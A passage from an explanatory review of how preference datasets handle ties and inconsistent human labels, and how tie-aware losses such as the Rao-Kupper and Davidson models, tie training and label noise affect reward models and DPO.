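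The labellers used a five-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues reduced to A, B or tie to analyse agreement. On 12.3% of all pairs, the three labellers gave three different answers, so the third vote produced no majority on about a quarter of the pairs that reached it. Three-way splits were more common for expressive speech (16.6%) than for regular speech (10.4%).

Zhang and colleagues then took the majority label for each pair and dropped all ties, which left 79,000 pairs. If pairs that received three different answers counted as ties, they made up about 12,000 of the 20,000 dropped pairs, even though only one of the three labellers had called each of them a tie. The 1,000 test pairs came only from those on which all three labellers agreed, so the reward model's 77.2% accuracy on this test does not show how accurate it is on contested pairs.

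Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averaged scores instead of holding a tie-break round. Three to five labellers scored each pair from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), with no zero. They removed a pair if any labeller marked both answers as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another. If those scores differed by more than two points, they removed the pair. Otherwise, they rounded the average of the three to a whole number.

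This procedure turns some majorities into ties. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, although two of the three labellers preferred A. If the three remaining labellers disagree about the winner, the opposing scores must be −1 and 1 to lie within two points of each other. The pair then becomes a tie. With any wider gap it drops out of the dataset, so a 2–1 vote never produces a winner.

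Wang and colleagues published these ties but left them out of reward-model training. A training toolkit from the same company, documented in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025), uses a different fallback rule. When the label is 0, the program makes response 1 both the chosen and the rejected response and logs a warning. Both scores are then identical, so the pair adds a constant to the loss and does not change the model. The effect is the same as dropping the pair, except that it still takes up a place in the training data.

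*SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image and video generators, used a two-stage majority vote to compare finished models, not to produce training labels. Twelve labellers worked in three groups of four, and each group judged outputs for the same 200 prompts, with a tie option. The majority in a group set that group's label, and an even split counted as a tie. A label shared by at least two groups became the final label. Otherwise the final label was a tie, which gave each model half a win.

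Splitting the labellers into groups can hide a clear lead. If two groups divide 2–2 and the third votes 4–0 for B, B leads eight votes to four overall. But two of the three group labels are ties, so the final label is also a tie.

Suppose each of the 12 labellers independently chooses A with probability 0.55 and nobody uses the tie option. Under a simple majority of all 12, A wins 52.7% of the time, B wins 26.1%, and 21.2% are ties. Under the two-stage vote, A wins 33.9% of the time, B wins 14.7%, and 51.4% are ties. If ties count as half wins, A's win rate is 63.3% under the simple majority and 59.6% under the two-stage vote.

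Yang and colleagues say their two-stage method reduces the influence of outlying judgements, but under these assumptions it also makes the models look more alike. They say much less about the 10,000 video pairs they trained on, which they describe as human-labelled and filtered.

### Scoring "both bad"

LMArena (2025), the organization behind Chatbot Arena, released 140,000 conversations in which each vote has one of four outcomes: model A, model B, tie or "both bad". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a processed version of these votes, assigns 1 to a win, 0.5 to a tie and 0 to a loss or a "both bad" vote.

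Suppose A wins 40 votes out of 100, B wins 40, and 20 voters reject both answers. If "both bad" scores 0 for each model, A and B both average 0.40. Anyone who saw only A's score and assumed that the two scores add up to one would conclude that B had won 60 to 40. Counting "both bad" as half a win for each model gives the correct result for a comparison, 50 to 50. A score of 0 is suitable for measuring how often people preferred a model's answer or found it at least acceptable.

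Lee tested a similar rule on Chatbot Arena votes by counting every tie against whichever model came first in a fixed order. He calculated how many votes a developer would need for a 90% chance of detecting the better model in a close contest, at the 10th percentile of margins. The developer would need 186 votes if ties were dropped, 300 if each tie gave both models half a vote, and 385 if ties counted against the first model.

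### How much the rule changes the labels

Jha (2026) compared several fallback rules in *Whose Gold?*, using real votes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators had assumed that labellers within a group would not differ, but the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. With two votes per group, every disagreement leaves the group without a majority, so a rule has to supply the label. Asking one expert to break ties would not solve this, because the label would often depend on which expert the developer asked.

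For each rule, Jha derived one label from the experts and another from the crowd workers, and counted how often the two labels had opposite winners. Jha also ranked the six models by each set of labels and counted how many changed rank. In the table, "A, B, tie" means that when a group's two answers differ, its label is whichever answer comes first in that order.

| Rule when a group disagrees | Expert and crowd labels differ | They name opposite winners | Models that change places |
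|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| No rule (only pairs on which both groups are unanimous) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

Jha's own ranking used "A, B, tie", which has the highest rate of opposite winners. The rule turns every split between A and B into a win for A. If the two experts split and both crowd workers choose B, the expert label is A and the crowd label is B, even though one of the experts agreed with the crowd.

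The lowest rate, 2.5%, comes from calling every disagreement a tie. The two groups can then have opposite winners only if both experts choose one answer and both crowd workers choose the other. The last row divides the same count, about 265 comparisons, by the 2,885 unanimous pairs instead of all 10,461, which makes the expert-crowd difference look almost four times as large.

Jha added a hypothetical rule, the order "A, tie, B", as a test. It put four of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders on the expert and crowd rankings. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the dataset, where B results outnumber A results by 1.78 to 1, and notes that the mirror-image rule moved no model. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because "A, B, tie" also favours A and moved no model.

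### Experts and crowd workers

On the 2,885 pairs that need no fallback rule, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. Jha found a similar rate, 8.5%, in 246 comparisons from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench on which both its creators and recruited experts had voted. In MultiPref, expert and crowd labels differed on 48.1% of pairs when the two models were close in quality and on 51.4% when they were far apart.

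These rates do not prove that experts and crowd workers want different things, because small groups from the same population would also disagree by chance. If all four labellers came from one population in which 80% prefer A, the two pairs would choose opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both pairs are unanimous. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so Jha could not check how often one pair of experts contradicts another.

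The six models ranked in the same order with experts as with crowd workers, but Jha shows that this was partly luck. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and 2.8 percentage points. The resulting change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two adjacent models in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places.

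Jha used these figures to estimate the chance that a change of labellers would reorder rankings of different sizes. In a six-model ranking with evenly spaced win rates, neighbours are 4.0 points apart and each pair has about a 6% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the five pairs swaps is 28%. If ten models cover the same range, the gaps shrink to 2.2 points and each pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs is then 86%. For 20 models, it is 99.97%.

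Resampling the real comparisons also gave 28% for six models, which supports the first estimate. The figures for larger boards are less certain because they assume that changes in win rates follow a bell curve and are independent across models, which Jha could check on only six models. Models in public rankings are often closer together than even spacing would put them, which would make swaps more likely.

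Averages over thousands of comparisons can stay stable while many individual labels change. A reward model trains on the individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the training data are reliable. The choice of labellers also affects tests of AI judges. Three language models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority.

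### What a dataset should store

Other researchers can apply a different rule only if the dataset contains the votes from before the original rule took effect. For each pair, a dataset should store:

- every vote as the labeller gave it, including its strength and whether a tie meant "both good" or "both bad"
- an anonymous identifier for each labeller, and the group the labeller came from
- the order of the votes, which of them belonged to a tie-break round, and whether the labeller could see earlier votes
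- the side of the screen on which each answer appeared
- the final label and the exact rule behind it, including the random seed if the rule was a coin flip
- the votes and pairs that the developer removed, with the reason

Existing datasets only partly meet these requirements. According to NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 includes up to three individual scores per pair as well as the overall score, so a user can recover a win for A from scores of −1, −1 and 1. But Wang and colleagues collected up to five votes on each pair and removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, so a user can't test how much that filtering changed the results.

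LMArena's release keeps the four outcomes separate, so anyone can undo the decision to score "both bad" as a loss. It also records each vote's session and its order within that session. About 30% of the votes follow an earlier vote in the same session, and the earlier result affects what the voter sees next. After a win, both new models continue from the winning answer, while after a tie or a "both bad" vote, each continues from the previous answer on its own side. If a researcher later relabels a tie as a win, the score for that vote changes, but the next two models will still have continued from separate answers.

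Jha looked for other datasets on which to repeat the comparison of experts and crowd workers, but two were unusable. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, so no two people judged the same pair. Several people judged each answer in HelpSteer2, but the dataset came with combined scores and no labeller identities.

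## How ties are used in training

The standard loss requires a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a tie provides neither. A developer who wants to train on ties must either turn them into wins or change the loss. This decision affects the size of the learned score gaps and how far training moves the model. In some experiments, it also affects which features of an answer the model relies on.

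### Dropping, halving or flipping a coin

Suppose many labellers compare A and B. A wins 50% of the votes, B wins 27%, and 23% are ties. The simple treatments lead the Bradley-Terry model to different score gaps:

- If the developer drops the ties, 50 votes for A remain against 27 for B, and the gap is 0.62.
- If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, A has 61.5% of the votes and the gap is 0.47.
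- If a coin flip picks the winner of each tie, the gap is also 0.47 on average.

A comes out ahead every time, but the size of the gap changes how far DPO trains the model to favor A. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.62, the target ratio of A's probability to B's is nearly 500 times the ratio in the starting model. With a gap of 0.47, it is about 110 times as high.

When each pair has only one vote, breaking a tie with a coin flip differs from counting it as half a win for each answer. The coin flip records one answer as the winner, and a large network that sees the pair several times can memorise that random result. Entering the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner, avoids this.

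Many developers drop near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO only on pairs in which the chosen answer was clearly better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such difficult pairs can destabilise training with the usual losses but still contain useful information. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes counting a tie as half a win for each side as a common heuristic, and argues that it is more natural to give ties their own probability.

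### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to people who cannot perceive small differences. Suppose a labeller perceives the true score gap, d = r_A − r_B, plus some random noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller chooses A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold, t. A wins only if the perceived difference is above t, B wins only if it is below −t, and anything in between is a tie. If the noise follows the logistic curve, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities are:

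P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(t + d))

P(tie) = (exp(2t) − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The last line is one minus the other two. With a score gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, A wins 50% of the time because the gap equals the threshold. B wins 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%, and the remaining 23% are ties. These percentages match the votes in the example above, so if people follow this model, dropping ties overstates the true gap of 0.5 and counting them as half wins understates it.

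Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970. He started from the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which here requires that A's chance of winning divided by B's chance equal exp(d), however common ties are. Davidson then made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances, which is the square root of their product. Together with the requirement that the three chances add up to one, this gives:

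P(A wins) = exp(d/2) / S

P(B wins) = exp(−d/2) / S

P(tie) = 2ν / S

where S = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν

The number ν controls how common ties are. Some papers, including *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), write ν where Chen and colleagues write 2ν, so ν in those papers is twice as large for the same data.

Setting ν to 0.324 allows a fair comparison of the models, because it gives two equally good answers the same 24.5% chance of a tie as a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5. If A scores 0.5 higher than B, Davidson's model then predicts that A wins 47.4% of the time and B wins 28.7%, with 23.9% ties. A's chance of winning is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times B's, as Luce's axiom requires. The Rao-Kupper model gives a ratio of 1.86, which violates the axiom.

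The axiom implies that adding a tie button turns the same fraction of each answer's votes into ties. Without the button, A gets 62.2% of the votes and B gets 37.8% in both models. With it, 24% of each answer's votes become ties in Davidson's model. In the Rao-Kupper model, 20% of A's votes and 29% of B's become ties, because a vote for the weaker answer is more often a close call. A developer could test which pattern is right by giving the button to half of the labellers.

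*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also notes that, among decided votes, Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry form but the Rao-Kupper model does not. Whether dropping ties distorts the gap therefore depends on how people vote. The table shows the gap a developer would learn from unlimited votes when the true gap is 0.5.

| Treatment of ties | If people follow Rao-Kupper | If people follow Davidson |
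|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Half a win each, or a random winner | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Fit the matching tie model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even under Davidson's model, dropping ties loses information, because a high share of ties is evidence that two answers are close. Neither model accounts for cycles, since both give each answer a single score.

A developer can also leave ties out of the model and decide afterwards which items are practically equal. Wainer (2022) does this for learning algorithms tested on many datasets in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*. The method estimates the probability that one algorithm beats another and treats the two as equivalent if this probability falls in a range the researcher has chosen. Unlike a non-significant result in an ordinary statistical test, this separates real equality from a lack of data.

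### Does forced choice shrink the gap?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, studied datasets whose labellers had no tie option. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and that anyone who would have declared a tie picks a winner at random. The votes are then the same, on average, as if each tie had counted as half a win for both answers. Liu and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on them learns gaps that are too small, by at most:

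log [(1 + exp(2t)) / (2 exp(t))]

For a threshold of 0.5, the largest possible error is 0.12. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues set exp(t) to 5, so equally good answers tie two thirds of the time. At this setting, a true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.28, and very large gaps shrink by nearly 0.96.

The result depends on forced guesses being random. In the Rao-Kupper model, a labeller below the threshold still leans slightly towards one answer. If labellers follow that leaning when forced to choose, their votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the gap does not shrink. The case for offering a tie option also depended on whether unsure labellers guess at random.

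Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the error in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, which has no ties. With exp(t) at 5, a small model's accuracy on test comparisons rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. They then applied the correction to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whose answers won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

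It is unclear why the correction helped. Liu and colleagues chose the value 5 using the same test comparisons on which the small model improved, which makes that gain look larger than it is. The published procedure also enlarges the gap before computing the loss, so training reaches its target with a smaller gap in the model itself, the opposite of the correction's purpose.

### Adding a tie outcome to DPO

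DPO and both tie models use only the difference between two scores, so adding ties requires only a small change to the method. For a pair in which A was preferred, the loss is −log P(A wins) under the chosen tie model. For a tied pair, the loss is −log P(tie), which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Chen and colleagues tested DPO with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie models. They set the parameters so that equally good answers would tie half of the time, which means a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1.10 and a Davidson ν of 1. If the language model gives a tied pair a gap of 1, the Rao-Kupper loss pushes the gap towards zero with a strength of 0.37 and the Davidson loss with a strength of 0.12. Ordinary DPO would push with a strength of 0.23 if a tie counted as half a win for each answer, so this effect does not require a tie model. Chen and colleagues did not test that option. Their baseline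 was ordinary DPO with one answer in each tied pair labelled the winner.

These ties came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, rather than from human labels. The researchers generated 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The table shows each method's best BLEURT score and the smallest drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, at which the method reached that score. It leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored higher by producing translations three times too long.

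| Training method | Best BLEURT score | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| DPO with Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality by half a point. The tie models avoided this loss and reached the same quality as DPO on clear pairs with less than half the drift, which developers generally want to keep low.

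In DPO, tied pairs reduce drift from the starting model. The trained model is identical to the starting model at first, so the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards is zero for every pair. Zero is already the ideal gap for a tied pair, so tied pairs help keep the model near its starting point as clear pairs change it.

The tie models did less well on French-to-English translation, where Chen and colleagues had only about 800 pairs of each kind. These models matched ordinary DPO on BLEURT, the measure used to build the pairs, but many versions produced overlong translations. On COMET, another automatic measure, the best Rao-Kupper version scored 86.1 and the best Davidson version 86.3, while ordinary DPO scored 86.5 both with and without tied pairs.

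The third task was to summarise Reddit posts. This dataset had no labelled ties because people had picked a winner for every pair. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model with DPO and, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest score gap as a tie. To check this choice, they swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained again. The win rate against human-written summaries went from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original labels on these pairs had added little. At the same β, the Rao-Kupper version won 68.0% and the Davidson version 68.8%. The best DPO run on clear pairs won 71.5%, but with much more drift. A reward model judged 256 summaries for each figure, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

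The tie models also made the language model's implied preferences more realistic. Chen and colleagues used each trained model to sort 7,960 new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, half of them tied, into wins and ties. With the Rao-Kupper formula, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the ties. It often rated one translation a near-certain winner when the two had almost equal scores. The version trained with the Rao-Kupper loss correctly classified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties.

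In the final version of the paper (2025), Chen and colleagues also report better results than ordinary DPO in mathematical reasoning and in further translation tests. According to slides by Chen, the ties in the mathematics data were pairs of correct solutions to problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. The ties in the new translation data were pairs that different automatic measures ranked in opposite orders, so they were closer to splits than to ties.

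### Ties from people and from AI judges

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO, usually with a threshold of 0.5. They trained the language models Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. Two answers with the same score counted as a tie. They varied the share of ties from 0% to 30% and tested the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored answers from 1 to 10.

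| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. With Mistral, however, it scored best when the data had no ties, and its score fell as the share of ties rose. Its advantage with Mistral must therefore come from the threshold, which requires the winner of a decided pair to have a larger lead, and not from the tied pairs. With Llama 3, a moderate share of ties may have helped.

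Guo and colleagues also ran the most direct of these tests on ties declared by people, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of ties in the training data from zero to 17% raised TODO's accuracy on 1,500 test votes from 76.80% to 78.47% and lowered DPO's from 77.47% to 76.33%. TODO's gain depended on its threshold, which was 0.1 for these figures. At 0.5, its accuracy rose only from 77.53% to 77.87%, a difference of about five votes.

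Liu and colleagues used language models to label pairs in HH-RLHF as ties when the models judged the two answers equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different shares of ties. The tie-aware version of DPO had a higher win rate against ordinary DPO as the share of ties rose, and the rate was clearly above 50% when every pair was tied.

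The extreme case in which every pair is tied provides little evidence about the value of ties. The tie-aware loss is already at its minimum when training begins, so the model hardly changes, while ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer one of two equally good answers. The comparison is therefore roughly between the starting model and a model trained on noise.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that small AI models allowed to declare ties provided better training data than large language models or human experts who had to choose a winner. The method separates ties into "both good" and "both bad", which the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models do not distinguish, and uses new training objectives for ties. The claim therefore concerns the whole method, and does not mean that small models judge answers better than experts do, or that experts would still provide worse data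 if they could declare ties.

Ties can also enter training through reinforcement learning. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a tournament between a language model's own moral arguments, in which some contests are tied. The researchers fit Rao-Kupper scores to the results and use them, after a penalty for length, as rewards. They also pull the scores towards a neutral value, because an argument that never loses would otherwise receive an unlimited score.

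### Tie training

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) use ties to address a different problem. Good answers often share features unrelated to their quality. If better answers also tend to be longer, each training step that rewards quality also rewards length. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with DPO or a reward model will rely partly on such features even if every label is correct and the data are unlimited. Among other things, they assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the weights only modestly.

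The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good outputs to the data and labels them at random or in both directions. The loss stays the same, so tie training is a new use of the half-win treatment.

Suppose a model compares two equally good hotels but gives one a lead of 1 because of its street number, which is irrelevant. If the label favours that hotel, training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. If the label favours the other hotel, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73, because the prediction was further off. The gap therefore shrinks over many balanced labels. Since the hotels' relevant features balance out, training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on the street number. Once that weight reaches zero, the updates from balanced labels cancel out.

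The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between hotels described in a prompt. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees had no bearing on this, but were almost perfectly correlated with the hotel's value in the training data. The researchers then tested the model on data in which this correlation was kept, removed or reversed.

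| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties whose irrelevant features were similar | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties whose irrelevant features differed widely | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties made up 30% of the data in the last two rows. They raised accuracy in the reversed test by up to 23 percentage points, with almost no loss in the ordinary test. The models trained with ties had more training data overall, but the last two rows had equal amounts, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. In an experiment with a simpler neural network, increasing the number of decided pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy in the reversed test at about 25%. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

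One critic objected that adding data in which the misleading correlation is absent seems "somewhat like cheating". Thornley and colleagues answer that the developer does not have to know which features are misleading. The responses in a varied set of ties will differ in many irrelevant features, and balanced labels weaken the model's reliance on all of them. A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better answer has less of some irrelevant feature, such as length. The model learns more from each such pair, but the developer must first identify the feature, and with too many of these pairs the model would learn to avoid it.

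Another objection is that developers cannot observe true quality, only which answers look good to a labeller. The critic suggested using careful judgements to find tied pairs, whose answers would look equally good on close inspection but not at a glance. Thornley and colleagues agreed that this would reduce reliance on superficial appeal, but said tie training could not correct errors that remain in the careful judgements. They have not yet tested the method on real preference data or on larger models.

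The objection is serious because a labeller who misses an error may declare a tie, as someone might with the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers. Tie training would then treat factual accuracy as an irrelevant feature, and the balanced labels would teach the model to give it less weight. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses would also push the two answers' scores closer together. Before training on a tie, a developer therefore needs some evidence that the labeller could have noticed a difference, such as a second judgement from someone who has checked the facts.

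## Labels that change when the question is asked again

The same labeller may judge a pair differently the second time. They may prefer the Ramaphosa answer on Monday and the Zuma answer on Thursday, although neither has changed. A dataset with one judgement per pair records only one of these choices.

### Why an answer changes

A labeller with a clear preference may make a random slip, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. The order of the answers or the wording of the question may also affect the choice. Or the labeller may have no preference and make one up on the spot because the screen requires a choice.

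Whether more votes help depends on why the labels change. The table shows the chance that A wins a majority. In the second column, every labeller prefers A but records the wrong answer 20% of the time. In the next two columns, labellers choose A 65% of the time when it is on the right and 45% when it is on the left. In the last column, nobody has a preference and everyone guesses.

| Votes | Random slips | Order effect, A always on the left | Order effect, sides vary at random | No view |
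|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 57% | 50% |
| 9 | 98% | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% | 84% | 50% |

Collecting more votes on the same pair averages out random slips, but it averages out an order effect only if the order of the responses varies. If response A always appears on the left and labellers tend to favour the left, more votes can make the developer more confident in the wrong winner. More votes also don't remove the effect of the question's wording if every labeller reads the same words.

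When people with no preference guess at random, the vote share settles near 50%, which correctly reflects a tie, but an odd number of votes still produces a winner. If they all pick the longer answer instead, collecting more votes doesn't remove that bias.

Order effects are hard to confirm in existing data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This may be because labellers favoured what they read last, or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how labellers read each pair, found no preference for either position. Labellers who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often.

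*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares people's ratings of the same content as text and as audio. It reports that moderate reliability took three or four labellers per item and that good reliability would cost about nine times as much as a single rating. A standard formula gives similar numbers. If one labeller's ratings have reliability ρ, the average of n labellers' ratings has reliability nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). When ρ is 0.25, averaging three labellers' ratings gives 0.5, which researchers commonly call moderate, and averaging nine gives 0.75, which they call good. Even highly reliable ratings can be wrong if the labellers all make the same mistake.

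### How often labellers repeat their choice

Few studies have asked people to compare the same two AI answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%).

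People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The other 24 choices may include ties as well as reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model on only the "much better" pairs, 291 of the 821 judgements.

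A repeat rate of 68% has more than one explanation. If labellers have a preference on every pair but choose the other answer by mistake 20% of the time, two of their choices on the same pair agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. The rate is also 68% if they have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and guess on the rest. More votes would reveal the preferred answer on every pair in the first case, but on only 36% of pairs in the second.

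In a much larger repeat test, which didn't involve AI answers, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Their paper, *Moral Change or Noise?*, analyses the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled.

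On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. A person who does so 20% of the time gives conflicting answers about 32% of the time when asked the same question twice, which is roughly the rate for the AI answers. Choices were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others changed without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that a changed answer may reflect further thought rather than an error. Averaging the old and new answers could then produce a preference the person never held.

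People may be more consistent when the task has explicit criteria. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), labellers followed five written rules to compare lists of causes and effects drawn from a text, and were 90.5% self-consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again in reverse order, and their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Neither study tested the same task without explicit criteria, so the criteria may not be the reason for the consistency.

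### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that a choice attributed to them is not the one they made, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF.

After some choices, the next page showed one answer labeled as the participant's choice and asked for a reason. In four trials per person, the page secretly showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants did not object in 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

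One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models, with manual checks, to try to match each explanation to one of the two answers. In 21% of swaps the explanation fitted the substituted answer, and in 34.5% it fitted the original choice even though the participant had not reported a swap. In another 35.5% the explanation was too vague to match. Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so, since nine who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

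The experiment shows that a written reason is weak evidence that a label records the labeller's own choice. It does not show that 91% of preferences are unstable, because the labellers did not compare the pairs a second time. A labeller who always prefers the more detailed answer could forget which one they picked, miss the swap and still make the same choice the next day. The swap was also harder to spot because the page showed only one answer, without an A or B label. Wu leaves repeat testing to future work.

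Choice blindness also casts doubt on self-reports of stability. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people who had contributed to PRISM reread their description of how an AI should behave about 22 months after writing it, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their general views may well have lasted, but people who accept a substituted choice as their own might also accept an old statement too readily.

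### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion took 32.6%.

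Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why the drops were so small. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A, which gives a score gap of 0.41. Reversing a random quarter of the votes leaves A with 55% and a gap of 0.20. The gap is half as large, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

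Reversing 10% of labels changed the smaller model's preferred answer on 11% of test pairs. If the reversals had only shrunk every gap between answers by the same factor, the order of the answers would not have changed. Accuracy still fell by less than a point, because nearly as many choices changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best answer to each prompt. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The picks' advantage over a random answer shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared when half were reversed, because the labels then contain no information.

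Even then, the corrupted model's own scores for its picks rose as it had more answers to choose from, because adding answers can't lower the highest score. A developer who watches only these scores could therefore see apparent progress from a model trained on noise.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its preferred answer on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap reversal and on 23% after the large-gap reversal.

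Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This result does not follow from the loss formula alone, because reversing the label on a clear pair produces a larger training update than reversing the label on a close one. The finding is worrying because labellers probably waver most on close pairs. But the experiment reversed the labels on all the close pairs, whereas labellers who guessed would reverse only about half of them.

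### Answers without a settled preference

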